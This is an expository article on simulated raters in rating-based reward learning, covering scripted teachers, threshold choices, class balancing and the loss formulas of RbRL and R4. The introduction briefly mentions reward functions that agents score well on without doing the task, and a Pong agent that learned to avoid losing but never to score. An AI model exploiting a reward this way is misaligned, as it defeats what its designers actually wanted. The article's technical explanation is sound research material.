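# Simulated raters in rating-based reward learning

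## What a simulated rater is and why researchers use one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to maximise the total reward. This requires a reward function that captures the task, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple reward function that roughly describes the goal will often produce behaviour that scores well without completing the task.

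Reward learning replaces a hand-written reward function with a learned one. In the rating-based form, a person watches short stretches of behaviour and grades each one individually, for instance as "bad", "neutral" or "good". A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict rewards that agree with the grades, and the agent then trains on those predictions. A simulated rater is a program that assigns the grades instead of a person. It usually adds up the task's known reward over each stretch and compares the total with fixed cut-offs to choose a grade.

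### The training loop

White, Wu and colleagues (2024) named the approach rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL) in their paper *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The problem they define has an environment with states and actions but no reward, and a scale of n rating classes from 0 (worst) to n-1 (best). The rater grades segments, which are short runs of consecutive states and actions. In their experiments, each segment lasted 50 time steps, and people watched it as a video of one to two seconds. A longer or complete run is called a trajectory.

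The loop itself comes from Christiano and colleagues, who built it for comparisons between segments. With ratings it has three parts:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to raise the sum of the predicted rewards.
2. The program cuts segments out of the agent's recent behaviour and sends some of them to the rater. White and colleagues trained several reward models side by side and picked the segments on which the models disagreed most.
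3. The program refits the reward model to all the ratings collected so far.

The reward model outputs a number for each state and action, but the rater grades only whole segments. Training therefore uses the predicted return, which is the sum of the model's outputs over a segment. Each grade constrains only the total of fifty predictions, so the model must learn from many overlapping examples which states and actions go with high grades.

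Some experiments collect all the ratings before the agent starts to train. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), which introduces a rating-based method named R4, uses this offline setting to compare learning methods without having to consider when to ask for feedback. A known weakness of this setting is that the agent can move into situations that the early feedback did not cover. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and played endless volleys.

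### Ratings and preferences

The older and more common kind of feedback is the pairwise preference, in which the rater sees two segments and picks the better one. Suppose a robot learning to walk staggers two steps and falls in segment A, and falls at once in segment B. A person who gives preferences will choose A, but that choice doesn't show that both segments are failures. A person who gives ratings will probably call both bad, which loses the information that A is better.

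White and colleagues argued for ratings on the grounds that a preference conveys a single bit of information and requires the rater to watch two segments, whereas a rating on a four-class scale can convey up to two bits and requires watching only one. They acknowledged that their method may learn a less refined reward because it does not try to separate segments within a class. They suggested starting with ratings and finishing with preferences.

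Researchers disagree about which kind of feedback people find easier to give. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), who introduced the widely used preference-learning method *PEBBLE*, likewise argued that people struggle to score an agent's behaviour reliably. But in a study by White and colleagues, 20 participants gave about 14 ratings a minute against 8.7 preferences, and described the preferences as more demanding. Those participants only had to sort clips into two classes, good and bad, which is much easier than the open-ended scoring the earlier researchers had in mind, so the speed advantage may not carry over to a ten-point scale.

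### Why researchers replace the person

A single training run needs little human labour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The labour adds up over repeated runs. Results in reinforcement learning vary a good deal from run to run, so researchers repeat each experiment with different random seeds, and they repeat the whole set for every design they want to compare. White and colleagues ran each setting of their simulated experiments ten times, with 1,000 ratings per run for a simulated two-legged walker and 2,000 for a four-legged robot. At the speed of their human participants, one setting would have taken about 12 hours of uninterrupted rating for the walker and 24 for the four-legged robot.

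Human ratings are also hard to keep consistent. One learning curve that Christiano and colleagues published, for a one-legged hopping robot, is irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. White and colleagues expected attention and fatigue to make ratings drift within a session. A program without added noise gives the same segment the same grade every time, so inconsistent grading can't explain a difference between two experiments. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings and five other kinds of feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, citing reproducibility and access to larger environments as their reasons.

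A third reason to use a simulated rater is that the experimenter knows its reward function. A person's reward function can't be observed directly, so when a person supplies the feedback and the agent does poorly, the experimenter cannot easily tell whether the method failed or the person wanted something else. With a simulated rater, the experimenter can check what the agent learned against the true return, which is the sum of the known reward over a segment or trajectory. The learner has no access to the true return.

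### From scripted teachers to simulated raters

Preference learning used simulated people, or scripted teachers, well before anyone simulated ratings. Christiano and colleagues noted that Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had drawn artificial feedback from a statistical model in 2012. Christiano and colleagues used a simpler version, which they named a synthetic oracle. Whenever the learner requested a comparison, the program chose the segment with the higher true return. It reported a tie when the returns were equal, which happened fairly often in games that seldom award points.

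This teacher never makes a mistake, and people do. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference learning, turned the perfect teacher into a family of imperfect ones. Their program takes two segments and works through four steps. It discards the pair if neither segment has a high enough true return. It declares a tie if the two returns lie close together. Otherwise it picks a winner at random, where the probability of choosing segment 1 over segment 2 is

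exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)).

Here R₁ and R₂ are the true returns, and β measures how rational the teacher is. A very large β reproduces the perfect teacher, and β = 0 makes both answers equally likely. Finally, the program reverses its answer with probability ε.

Each of the benchmark's imperfect teachers changes only one of these settings from its ideal value. "Stoc" sets β to 1, which makes errors common when two segments are nearly equal and rare when they are far apart. "Mistake" reverses one answer in ten, however obvious the right answer is. "Skip" discards poor pairs, and "Equal" declares ties. "Myopic" imitates a viewer who remembers mainly the end of a clip by multiplying each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it. In a fifty-step segment, the first step therefore counts for about 0.5% as much as the last.

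The two preference-learning algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with teachers whose answers were correct, but often did poorly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers. On the four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the perfect teacher, so withholding an answer can be more useful than forcing a choice between two similar clips. The Mistake teacher has since become a standard test. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed a method specifically to filter out its wrong answers.

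*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) used a scripted teacher to score whole episodes of 300 steps. White and colleagues used B-Pref's experimental setup but replaced its comparisons with ratings computed from the true return. More recently, *MAVRL* (2026) simulates both preferences and ratings, and samples the ratings with probabilities that depend on a segment's return. Researchers also still use scripted preferences. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human teachers.

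A perfect preference teacher can be simulated from the true reward alone, because the reward determines which of two segments is better. Simulating a rater also requires cut-off values, which someone has to choose, because the reward doesn't determine which segments are "good". Two simulated raters with the same reward function and no errors can therefore grade the same segment differently if their cut-offs differ.

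### The reward that the method is meant to do without

Rating-based learning is meant for tasks that have no reward function, but a simulated rater of this kind needs one to produce ratings. Researchers can therefore use such a rater only on tasks where rating-based learning is unnecessary, because the agent could train directly on the reward function.

A simulated rater that relies on the environment's own reward can't teach a goal which that reward doesn't measure. Christiano and colleagues taught the hopping robot to do backflips, as did White and colleagues, but the environment's reward was for a different goal, so a simulator built on it would have graded the clips for the wrong skill. Christiano and colleagues instead answered 900 queries themselves, in less than an hour. White and colleagues recruited six participants and afterwards judged the results by watching videos, because there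 was no score for backflips.

A simulation can still test whether a method recovers a known reward from coarse grades, and there is little reason to expect a method that fails with consistent ratings to do better with inconsistent ones. The test is easier than real use partly because the true return both produces the ratings and measures the outcome, so the rater and the experimenter want exactly the same thing. Error rates do not capture this difference. A human rater can want something different from the experimenter, which sometimes helps the learner. On a simulated four-legged "ant", Christiano and colleagues got significantly better results from human comparisons than from the oracle's, apparently because they had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. Kharyal and colleagues consider the reliance on simulation alarming, citing a review of work from 2012 to 2024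 in which fewer than half of the proposed preference-learning algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors.

### Rater thresholds and learner boundaries

A simulated rater's cut-off values, called rater thresholds, are values of the true return. A strict rater has high thresholds and a lenient rater has low ones. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest case, which has two classes. If a segment can earn at most 50, the threshold between "bad" and "good" can lie anywhere from 0 to 50.

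RbRL has its own cut-off values, called the learner boundaries. It first rescales the predicted returns so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1, and it places the boundaries on this scale. RbRL has no access to the rater thresholds, so it counts how many segments the rater put in each class and sets the boundaries so that each class contains the same number of predicted returns as the rater gave it. The invented figures below show six segments early in training, when the reward model still ranks C and D in the wrong order.

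| Segment | True return | Rating, threshold 25 | Rating, threshold 40 | Predicted return (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | bad | bad | 0.00 |
| B | 12 | bad | bad | 0.20 |
| C | 20 | bad | bad | 0.55 |
| D | 30 | good | bad | 0.35 |
| E | 38 | good | bad | 0.80 |
| F | 46 | good | good | 1.00 |

With the threshold at 25, the rater calls three segments bad. RbRL sorts the predicted returns and puts its boundary halfway between the third and fourth lowest, at 0.45. Three segments now fall below the boundary, but they include D instead of C, which the rater called bad. Training on this mismatch pushes the reward model toward the correct order. With the threshold at 40, the rater calls five segments bad and the boundary moves to 0.90. Every segment is now on the correct side, and the ratings no longer contain any evidence that C and D are in the wrong order.

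The two kinds of cut-off are easy to confuse, partly because the literature calls both "boundaries". The experimenter fixes the rater thresholds, while the learner boundaries shift whenever the reward model changes or new ratings arrive. A method can also work without learner boundaries. R4 has none and uses only the order of the classes, but Kharyal and colleagues still needed rater thresholds to simulate its ratings.

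### Two ways of judging a learned reward

Most experiments judge a learned reward by training an agent on it and measuring the true return the agent earns, called its downstream return. B-Pref divides this by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a ratio of 1 means no loss. The ratio can exceed 1. On the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, agents trained with 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward assigned credit earlier to behaviour that tends to lead to success.

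Downstream return is what a user would ultimately care about, but it measures the reward model and the training algorithm together. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, pointed out that it is also computationally expensive and tempts designers to fit a reward to one particular algorithm. They proposed to compare orderings instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient takes pairs of trajectories and checks whether a reward function ranks each pair as a person does. In a simulation the true reward can take the person's place. If P pairs agree, Q pairs disagree, X pairs are tied only under the learned reward and Y pairs only under the reference, the coefficient is

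(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

The coefficient runs from -1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. The six segments in the table form 15 pairs, and the two orders differ only on C and D, so the coefficient is 13/15, or about 0.87.

The two measures can rank methods differently. In a running task with a two-legged "cheetah", Kharyal and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.88 for the reward learned by PEBBLE and 0.60 for the one learned by R4. Yet the agents trained with R4 earned an average true return of 748, against 464 for PEBBLE. One plausible reason is that the coefficient weights every pair equally, including pairs of poor runs that a competent agent will never repeat, while an agent in training needs the reward to be accurate for what it is likely to try next.

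## How true returns are turned into ratings

A simulated rater with n classes needs n − 1 rater thresholds. Researchers have published four ways of choosing them, and the choice alone can change a segment's rating from "bad" to "good".

An invented example shows the differences. Ten segments have true returns of 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 18, 31 and 47, and the highest possible return is 50. The rater has three classes: "bad" (0), "neutral" (1) and "good" (2). Most of the returns are low, as they are when an agent has begun to learn but still usually fails.

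### Dividing a range into equal parts

White and colleagues used the simplest recipe:

1. Find the lowest and the highest true return that a segment could possibly have.
2. Divide the distance between them by the number of classes.
3. Place the thresholds at equal steps of that width.
4. Give each segment the class of the interval that contains its true return.

If the lowest possible return is 0 and the highest is M, a segment with true return R gets the rating

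min(n − 1, ⌊nR / M⌋),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The minimum keeps a segment that earns exactly M in the top class.

The walker and the four-legged robot in these experiments come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks in which the reward at every time step is between 0 and 1. The return of a 50-step segment is therefore at most 50, so the experimenter knows before running anything that M is 50. In the example, the thresholds are 16.7 and 33.3, and the rater rates seven segments bad, two neutral and one good.

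Other tasks don't have such convenient limits. In Reacher, where a simulated arm has to touch a target, the reward is a penalty for distance and effort, so returns are negative. The best possible return is about 0, but the experimenter has to estimate the worst. The Reacher clips that Kharyal and colleagues showed to human raters had true returns from −45.03 to −2.86. In Half Cheetah, a running task, the reward grows with speed and has no fixed maximum.

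A correct maximum can also be a poor guide to the returns agents actually earn, because a segment earns 50 only if every step is perfect. On the four-legged robot, White and colleagues got worse results as they added rating classes, and they named threshold placement as a possible cause. They expected better-chosen thresholds to improve performance.

When researchers compare scales of different lengths, even division changes the rater's standard along with the number of classes. With two classes, the boundary between the worst and best ratings is a return of 25. With six, the best rating is harder to get because it starts at 41.7, and the worst is easier to avoid because it ends at 8.3.

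Rose and colleagues use the same division but choose M themselves, so it need not be the real maximum. If M is 15 in the example, the thresholds fall at 5 and 10, and the minimum in the formula puts everything above 15 in the top class. This rater is much more lenient, since a segment now needs a return of 10 to count as good, compared with 33.3 before. The class sizes become 2, 4 and 4. The drawback is that the segments that earned 12 and 47 receive the same rating. An agent that always earns more than 10 would be rated "good" every time, so the ratings would not show it how to improve further.

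The table compares these two divisions to equal-count buckets, where the experimenter sets the thresholds so that each class holds about the same number of segments.

| Source of the thresholds | Thresholds | "Bad" | "Neutral" | "Good" | Pairs in different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 divided evenly | 16.7, 33.3 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 | 18, 31 | 47 | 23 of 45 |
| 15 divided evenly | 5, 10 | 2, 3 | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 12, 18, 31, 47 | 32 of 45 |
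| Equal counts | 5.5, 10.5 | 2, 3, 5 | 6, 8, 9 | 12, 18, 31, 47 | 33 of 45 |

Two segments in the same class give the learner no evidence about which is better. The last column therefore shows how much of the true order the learner can get from the ratings. For a given number of classes, it is highest when the classes are equal in size. But the column counts all pairs equally, and some may be more useful than others. Only the division of 50 puts the segment that earned 47 in a different class from the ones that earned 31 and 18, and an agent that already earns 18 needs to learn that difference.

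The segment with a return of 5 lies exactly on a threshold when M is 15. The formula puts it in the upper class, following the same convention that Kharyal and colleagues state for their own thresholds. The opposite convention would put it in the lower class and give class sizes of 3, 3 and 4. Such ties are rare when rewards are fine-grained decimals but common in games that award whole points, so a description of a simulated rater should include the rule for them.

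### Why the lowest class fills first

An untrained robot falls over or twitches on the spot and earns very little reward, and only a fairly competent robot reaches thresholds that divide the full range of returns. With three equal-width classes, a segment has to average a third of the maximum reward per step to leave the lowest class. Suppose the first seven segments of the example, with returns from 2 to 12, come from the start of training. The rater that divides 50 into three equal classes calls all seven bad, so after seven queries the learner can't order any of the 21 pairs. The rater that divides 15 puts two segments in the lowest class, four in the middle and one at the top, so the learner can order 14 of the pairs.

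The shortage of higher ratings can last, because an agent needs a useful reward model to improve, and training one requires varied ratings. In experiments by Kharyal and colleagues, agents trained with RbRL on Walker-walk, where a two-legged robot has to walk, ended with an average true return of 77 over episodes of 1,000 steps, or about 4 per 50 steps. A rater that divided the range from 0 to 50 into equal classes would put a segment with that average return in the lowest class if there were 12 or fewer classes. Choosing queries cleverly helps only a little, because the learner has to pick them from what the agent has done.

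*RbRL2.0* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) points out that low-rated segments are often abundant in both preference-based and rating-based learning, and introduces a method that makes further use of them. Besides training a reward model, the method treats every segment below the top class as a failure and pushes the agent's policy away from the behaviour in it. The push is strongest for the lowest class. In the experiments, its weight was 1 for class 0 and 0.5 for class 1, and it roughly halved again for each further class.

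In this method, the thresholds determine what counts as a failure. If a rater sets the thresholds by dividing 50 in the ten-segment example, the segments that earned 18 and 31 are neutral, and the method pushes the policy away from them with a weight of 0.5. If the rater divides 15 instead, both segments are good and the method does not push the policy away from them. A crowded lowest class also limits the method, which treats all segments in a class alike. With three classes, the method did slightly worse than RbRL on two of six tasks, which Wu and colleagues attributed to the broad, undifferentiated group of low-rated segments. The gaps were smaller than the standard errors, so they may have been due to chance.

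Wu and colleagues give no thresholds or other rule for assigning segments to their three to six classes. Their algorithm includes only a step in which people rate the trajectories, and they write that they used the built-in rewards purely to evaluate the trained agents. For future work, they propose using psychology's "just noticeable difference", the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect. Unlike an even division of the reward range, thresholds chosen on that basis would reflect what raters can tell apart.

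### Fitting the buckets to sample behaviour

Metz and colleagues did not need a theoretical maximum, because they measured the returns that agents earn in practice. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train several agents on the true reward and save copies of them at different stages of training.
2. Let the saved copies act, and cut their behaviour into segments of up to 50 steps. Each segment starts at a random point and stops early if the episode ends.
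3. Compute the discounted return of each segment.
4. Take a calibration set of segments and divide the range of its discounted returns into ten buckets of equal width.
5. Rate each segment from 1 for the lowest bucket to 10 for the highest.

For each task they used 20 saved copies from four agents and generated five separate datasets of 10,000 segments.

A discounted return multiplies each step's reward by a factor γ once for every earlier step, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, the last step of a fifty-step segment counts about 61% as much as the first. A robot that walks well and then stumbles will get a higher discounted return than one that stumbles first and then walks well, even if their undiscounted totals are equal. The "Myopic" teacher in B-Pref does the reverse, giving most weight to the end of a clip.

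Early endings affect the rating too. When a robot falls and the episode stops, the segment contains fewer rewards, so its total is usually lower, which is reasonable. But a segment that starts ten steps before an episode's time limit also contains only ten rewards, so it can get a low rating for good behaviour.

Without discounting, the returns in the ten-segment example run from 2 to 47, so ten buckets are each 4.5 wide. Four segments get a rating of 1, two get a 2, and the other four get a 3, a 4, a 7 and a 10, leaving 5, 6, 8 and 9 unused. With three buckets, the thresholds are 17 and 32, which sort the segments the same way as the division of 50 does.

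That agreement depends on what the calibration set contains. If it held only the seven segments with returns up to 12, the thresholds would drop to 5.3 and 8.7, and half of the ten segments would count as good. Equal-width buckets are also sensitive to a single extreme value, because the lowest and highest returns determine all the thresholds. Removing just the segment with a return of 47 from the calibration set would lower the upper threshold from 32 to 21.3. Metz and colleagues guarded against an unrepresentative set by sampling from many stages of training, which required first training agents to a high level on the true reward.

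Equal-width buckets suit this team's training method, which penalised the squared difference between the rating and the reward model's predicted return. With equal widths, the rating is a rounded and rescaled version of the discounted return, so the reward model is still trained towards something close to the true reward. Equal-count buckets would distort the target. If each of the ten segments had its own class, the step from the lowest rating to the next would stand for 1 point of return and the step to the highest would stand for 16, but the reward model would be trained to treat the two steps as equal.

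The calibration set can also go out of date. When ratings arrive during training, Metz and colleagues start with buckets from an initial dataset and update them as new behaviour comes in. This keeps the ratings spread over the scale, but it means the same segment can get a high rating early in training and a lower one later.

They explored a different input as well. A segment's return depends partly on where it starts, and a robot that begins on its back will earn little for a while even if it gets up as fast as possible. The alternative is to grade a segment by its optimality gap, which is roughly the reward that an expert would have expected minus the reward that the agent secured:

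gap = V(s₀) − (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_(H−1) + γᴴV(s_H)).

V(s) is the expert's estimate of all future reward from state s, H is the length of the segment, and s₀ and s_H are the states at its start and end. For example, ignoring the discount, suppose the expert expects 400 from the starting state, and the agent earns 5 and reaches a state worth 395. The gap is 0, so the segment gets the best rating despite its low return. Metz and colleagues thought this was closer to how people rate, since studies suggest that people judge behaviour relative to what they expect. On the simulated locomotion tasks, however, the expert's estimates differed little between states except after serious failures. The gaps were then nearly the returns with the sign reversed, and the main experiments used the returns.

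### Balancing the classes

Kharyal and colleagues chose their return thresholds by hand. In the offline experiments, they trained an agent on the true reward and stored its trajectories with their true returns. They used the thresholds to sort the trajectories into classes, then drew the same number from each class. They trained both R4 and RbRL on this balanced dataset. They used four classes each for Reacher and a double-pendulum balancing task, and six for Half Cheetah. They do not give the threshold values, so another researcher could follow the procedure but not reproduce the ratings.

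Balanced drawing and equal-count buckets both give classes of equal size, but balanced drawing keeps the thresholds fixed and discards the surplus segments, while equal-count buckets keep every segment by moving the thresholds. If the ten segments fall into classes of 7, 2 and 1, a balanced draw can take only one from each class, so seven of the ten go unused.

Balanced drawing keeps the meaning of "good" fixed. With equal-count buckets, a segment's rating depends on the other segments being rated, as in grading on a curve. Suppose the agent improves, and segments with returns of 35, 40 and 44 replace those with returns of 2, 3 and 5. New equal-count thresholds would demote the segments with returns of 12, 18 and 31 from good to neutral, and those with 6, 8 and 9 from neutral to bad, even though their returns have not changed.

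Balancing the classes takes no extra effort with a simulated rater, because it can grade every stored trajectory before the experimenter decides which to keep. But if 70% of the segments are bad, 20% neutral and 10% good, a person has to rate about 100 of them to supply ten of each class, and the experimenter then discards 70 of the ratings.

Real raters do not produce balanced classes on their own. Kharyal and colleagues also asked eight people to rate clips on scales of their own choosing, and the classes were very uneven. Some participants put only one clip in certain classes. The researchers trained on a random sample of 100 ratings from each participant without balancing the classes.

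RbRL and R4 handle this unevenness differently. RbRL adds up its training error over all rated segments, so a class with many members has more influence than a class with few. For every update, R4 draws 64 groups, each containing one trajectory from each class, and checks whether the reward model ranks each group correctly. With classes of 7, 2 and 1, the only good segment appears in all 64 groups, while each bad segment appears in about nine. This keeps the bad segments from outweighing the good one, but if the lone "good" rating is a mistake, it affects every group.

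### R4's changing scale

For online training, where ratings arrive while the agent learns, Kharyal and colleagues dealt with the crowded lowest class by changing the scale partway through. The simulated rater uses narrow buckets at the low end for the first 40 ratings, and the experimenter then merges some of them. On most tasks the agent receives ten ratings per feedback session, so the finer scale lasts for four sessions. The table gives the buckets for Walker-walk, whose scale runs from 0 to 1,000:

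| Stretch of the scale | First 40 ratings | Later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | 6 classes, each 10 wide | 2 classes, each 30 wide |
| 60 to 100 | 2 classes, each 20 wide | 1 class, 40 wide |
| 100 to 200 | 2 classes, each 50 wide | 1 class, 100 wide |
| 200 to 600 | 4 classes, each 100 wide | 4 classes, each 100 wide |
| 600 to 1,000 | 2 classes, each 200 wide | 2 classes, each 200 wide |
| Whole scale | 16 classes | 10 classes |

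Half of the original 16 classes cover returns below 100, a tenth of the full range. The rater can therefore distinguish a robot that collapses at once from one that staggers a little first, which it can't do when the range is divided evenly. Later, only three classes cover returns below 100, while the classes above 200 stay the same. Each new class merges whole old classes, so the program can convert the first 40 ratings to the new scale without processing the segments again.

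The thresholds for other tasks also depend on knowing what poor agents typically earn. In Walker-stand, where the robot only has to stand up, the first scale has 13 classes, four of which cover returns from 130 to 170. Agents trained with the preference-learning method PEBBLE ended this task with an average return of 154, so an agent that makes little progress lands in the middle of that range. Evenly spaced thresholds would not divide it so finely. Humanoid-stand, in which a humanoid robot has to stand, uses a single list of 14 classes throughout training, and the lowest class runs only from 0 to 0.01.

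Kharyal and colleagues relate the change of scale to two ideas from research on how patients report fatigue and quality of life. "Response shift" is a change in how people answer a question about themselves even though what they are reporting may not have changed, and "recalibration" is a change in the internal standard they use to answer. Something similar may happen to a person who watches a robot learn. While every clip shows a failure, small differences between failures seem worth grading, but after the first competent clips, the same failures may all seem equally bad.

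The simulation captures only part of this. It changes the scale after a fixed number of ratings, whereas a person would presumably react to what they have seen. It also makes the rater less precise about poor behaviour without reversing any earlier judgement. A return of 65 moves from the seventh class from the bottom to the third, but it ranks no lower than a return of 55 on either scale. A person whose standard drifts while the scale stays the same could call a clip good one day and bad the next, and a learner that pools both days' ratings would then get contradictory information.

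The published lists also don't fully match the general description of the method. In the description, the narrow buckets merge into a single "low quality" class, and a new class is added when a return falls outside the current range. But the Walker-walk list keeps three classes below 100, and its classes cover the whole range from the start. The two could both be right if a class is used in training only once it has a member. R4's training groups need a trajectory from each class, so the program has to leave out empty classes.

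### Applying episode thresholds to short segments

The thresholds in these lists go up to 1,000, the maximum return for a full 1,000-step episode. But the rater in the online experiments grades 50-step segments, whose returns cannot exceed 50. Kharyal and colleagues do not explain how they applied the thresholds to these segments.

The program can't have compared each segment's plain return with the listed class ranges. In Walker-stand, the lowest class covers returns from 0 to 100, so every segment would have received the same rating and R4 would have had nothing to learn from. Yet R4's agents averaged a return of 594 on that task, well ahead of the other methods. The program may instead have multiplied each segment's return by 20 to put it on the scale of a full episode, or given each segment the class of the whole episode that contained it.

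The two readings lead to quite different ratings. Under one, multiplying the returns in the ten-segment example by 20 gives values from 40 to 940. These fall into eight of the 16 classes on the first Walker-walk scale and seven of the ten on the later one, so the segments remain well separated. Under the other reading, the rating describes the whole episode and may not fit the segment. If a robot lies on the ground for 500 steps and then walks perfectly for 500, its episode earns about 500. A segment from either half would get the rating for 500, although one from the first half earns almost nothing and one from the second almost 50. This problem does not arise in the offline Reacher experiment, because a Reacher episode lasts only 50 steps.

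## What the mathematics says about a change of standard

An experimenter who simulates ratings chooses the rater thresholds, but neither RbRL nor R4 receives them. A stricter or more lenient standard can therefore change the learned reward only by changing which segments get which rating. The size of this effect depends on each method's loss, the quantity that training is designed to minimize.

### How RbRL computes its loss

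When it updates the reward model, the method of White and colleagues goes through four steps:

1. It rescales the predicted returns. If P is the predicted return of a segment, and P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest predicted returns among the rated segments, the normalised predicted return is G = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).
2. It places the learner boundaries b₀, b₁, …, bₙ on this scale, with b₀ = 0 and bₙ = 1. As in the introductory example, it sets them so that each class contains as many values of G as the rater gave it segments.
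3. It converts each segment's G into a probability for every class, using the formula below.
4. It takes the probability that step 3 gave to the segment's actual rating, and adds minus the logarithm of that probability to the loss. This is the cross-entropy. A segment adds 0.1 if its actual rating had a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it had a probability of 0.1.

The probability of class i in step 3 is

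Q_i = exp(−k(G − b_i)(G − b_(i+1))) / Σ_j exp(−k(G − b_j)(G − b_(j+1))).

The exponent is positive only for the class whose boundaries enclose G, so that class is the most likely. Rose and colleagues call k the confidence index because a larger k puts more of the probability on that class, as if the rater were more certain.

None of the steps uses a rater threshold. The six segments in the introductory example had true returns of 5, 12, 20, 30, 38 and 46. Every threshold above 20 and up to 30 produces the same ratings for these segments, so a given reward model has the same loss under all of them. Raising the threshold from 30 to 31 changes one rating, which changes the class sizes and the learner boundary.

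The rescaling in the first step also removes some of the information in a rating. If the segments are equally long, adding a constant to every predicted reward leaves G unchanged. One argument for ratings over preferences was that a person can call two segments bad instead of only picking the better one. RbRL can use that judgement only by comparing those segments with others that have different ratings.

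If there are no other ratings, the loss can even be misleading. White and colleagues set an unused class's upper boundary equal to its lower one, so with two classes and no "good" ratings, the boundary between the classes is at 1. The loss then falls as the values of G fall, but the rescaling always keeps at least one segment at 1. Taken literally, the formula gives the lowest loss to a reward model that lifts one segment far above the rest, even though the ratings provide no reason to choose any particular segment.

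### What remains when the squares cancel

Multiplying out the exponent gives

−kG² + k(b_i + b_(i+1))G − k·b_i·b_(i+1).

The term −kG² is the same for every class, so it cancels when the formula divides by the sum. With two classes and one boundary b between them, the probability of "good" becomes

Q(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(G − b))).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through one half at G = b. The formula for B-Pref's imperfect preference teacher has the same shape, with the difference between two segments' returns in place of G − b. A two-class rating therefore works like a preference between the segment and an imaginary segment whose normalised return is b, and a change of standard changes that return.

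In the simplified formula with two classes, the probability of "good" keeps rising as G increases to 1, and the probability of "bad" keeps rising as G decreases to 0. This contradicts White and colleagues' statement that a class's probability is highest when G lies midway between its two boundaries and falls steadily on either side. Their description is true of the numerator in step 3, but the denominator also changes with G.

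The same is true of the lowest and highest classes on any longer scale. White and colleagues illustrate their formula with five classes of equal width and k = 30. The lowest class then has a probability of 0.76 at its midpoint and 0.92 at G = 0. The three classes in between peak at or very near their midpoints, but uneven widths can move a class's peak far from its midpoint. With three classes, boundaries at 0.9 and 0.95, and the same k, the middle class peaks at about G = 0.98, which lies inside the top class.

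The loss pushes the worst-rated segments towards the bottom of the scale and the best-rated ones towards the top, instead of pulling each group towards the middle of its class.

RbRL's cross-entropy loss takes the order of the classes into account, because all the class probabilities depend on the single number G and fall with distance from the class that contains it. For example, with five equal classes and k = 30, a segment that the rater put in class 3 adds 1.5 to the loss if its predicted return lies in the middle of class 4, and 5.3 if it lies in the middle of class 1. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loss ignores this order, so that it does not treat a rating of 3 as closer to 4 than to 1. That would be true of a classifier with a separate, unconstrained output for each class.

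As a remedy, Wu and colleagues add a second loss that trains the predicted return towards a target computed from the rating. For a 50-step segment and their settings, the targets for ratings of 0, 1 and 2 are 0, about 3.3 and about 3.9. The step from the lowest rating to the next is almost five times as large as the step after it, so the lower threshold has much more influence on the targets than the upper one. Wu and colleagues report better results than RbRL on six simulated tasks. RbRL's loss already includes the order of the classes, so the improvement must have some other cause, possibly the fixed targets.

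### How sharp the boundaries are

The confidence index k determines which segments influence training most. With k = 1 and a boundary at 0.5, the probability of "good" stays between 0.38 and 0.62, so every segment gets a push of similar strength, whether or not it is already on the correct side. With k = 30, a "good" segment at 0.6 has a probability of 0.95 and one at 0.4 has 0.05, so nearly all the push goes to segments on the wrong side.

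Rose and colleagues tried five values of k from 0.1 to 10 on three tasks, with two and with six classes. In four of the six combinations, k = 1 gave the highest average return, and they recommend values near 1. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Wu and colleagues used k = 30, so researchers have not agreed on how sharp the boundaries should be.

The number of classes affects sharpness as well. The ratio of the probabilities of two neighbouring classes is

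Q_i / Q_(i−1) = exp(k(b_(i+1) − b_(i−1))(G − b_i)),

so a boundary between two narrow classes is blurrier than one between two wide classes. With k = 1 and six equal classes, a segment at the very top of the scale has only a 22% probability of the best rating, barely more than the 17% it would have if all six ratings were equally likely. An experimenter who adds classes without raising k therefore also makes the modelled rater less certain.

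### The alternative formula

Rose and colleagues proposed a different class probability, based on the distance between G and the midpoint mᵢ of each class:

Q_i = exp(−k(G − m_i)²) / Σ_j exp(−k(G − m_j)²).

The term −kG² cancels here too. The remaining expression differs from the original formula by a factor of exp(−kw_i²/4), where w_i is the width of class i. If all classes are equally wide, this factor cancels and the two formulas are identical. Otherwise, the new formula lowers the probability of wide classes relative to narrow ones.

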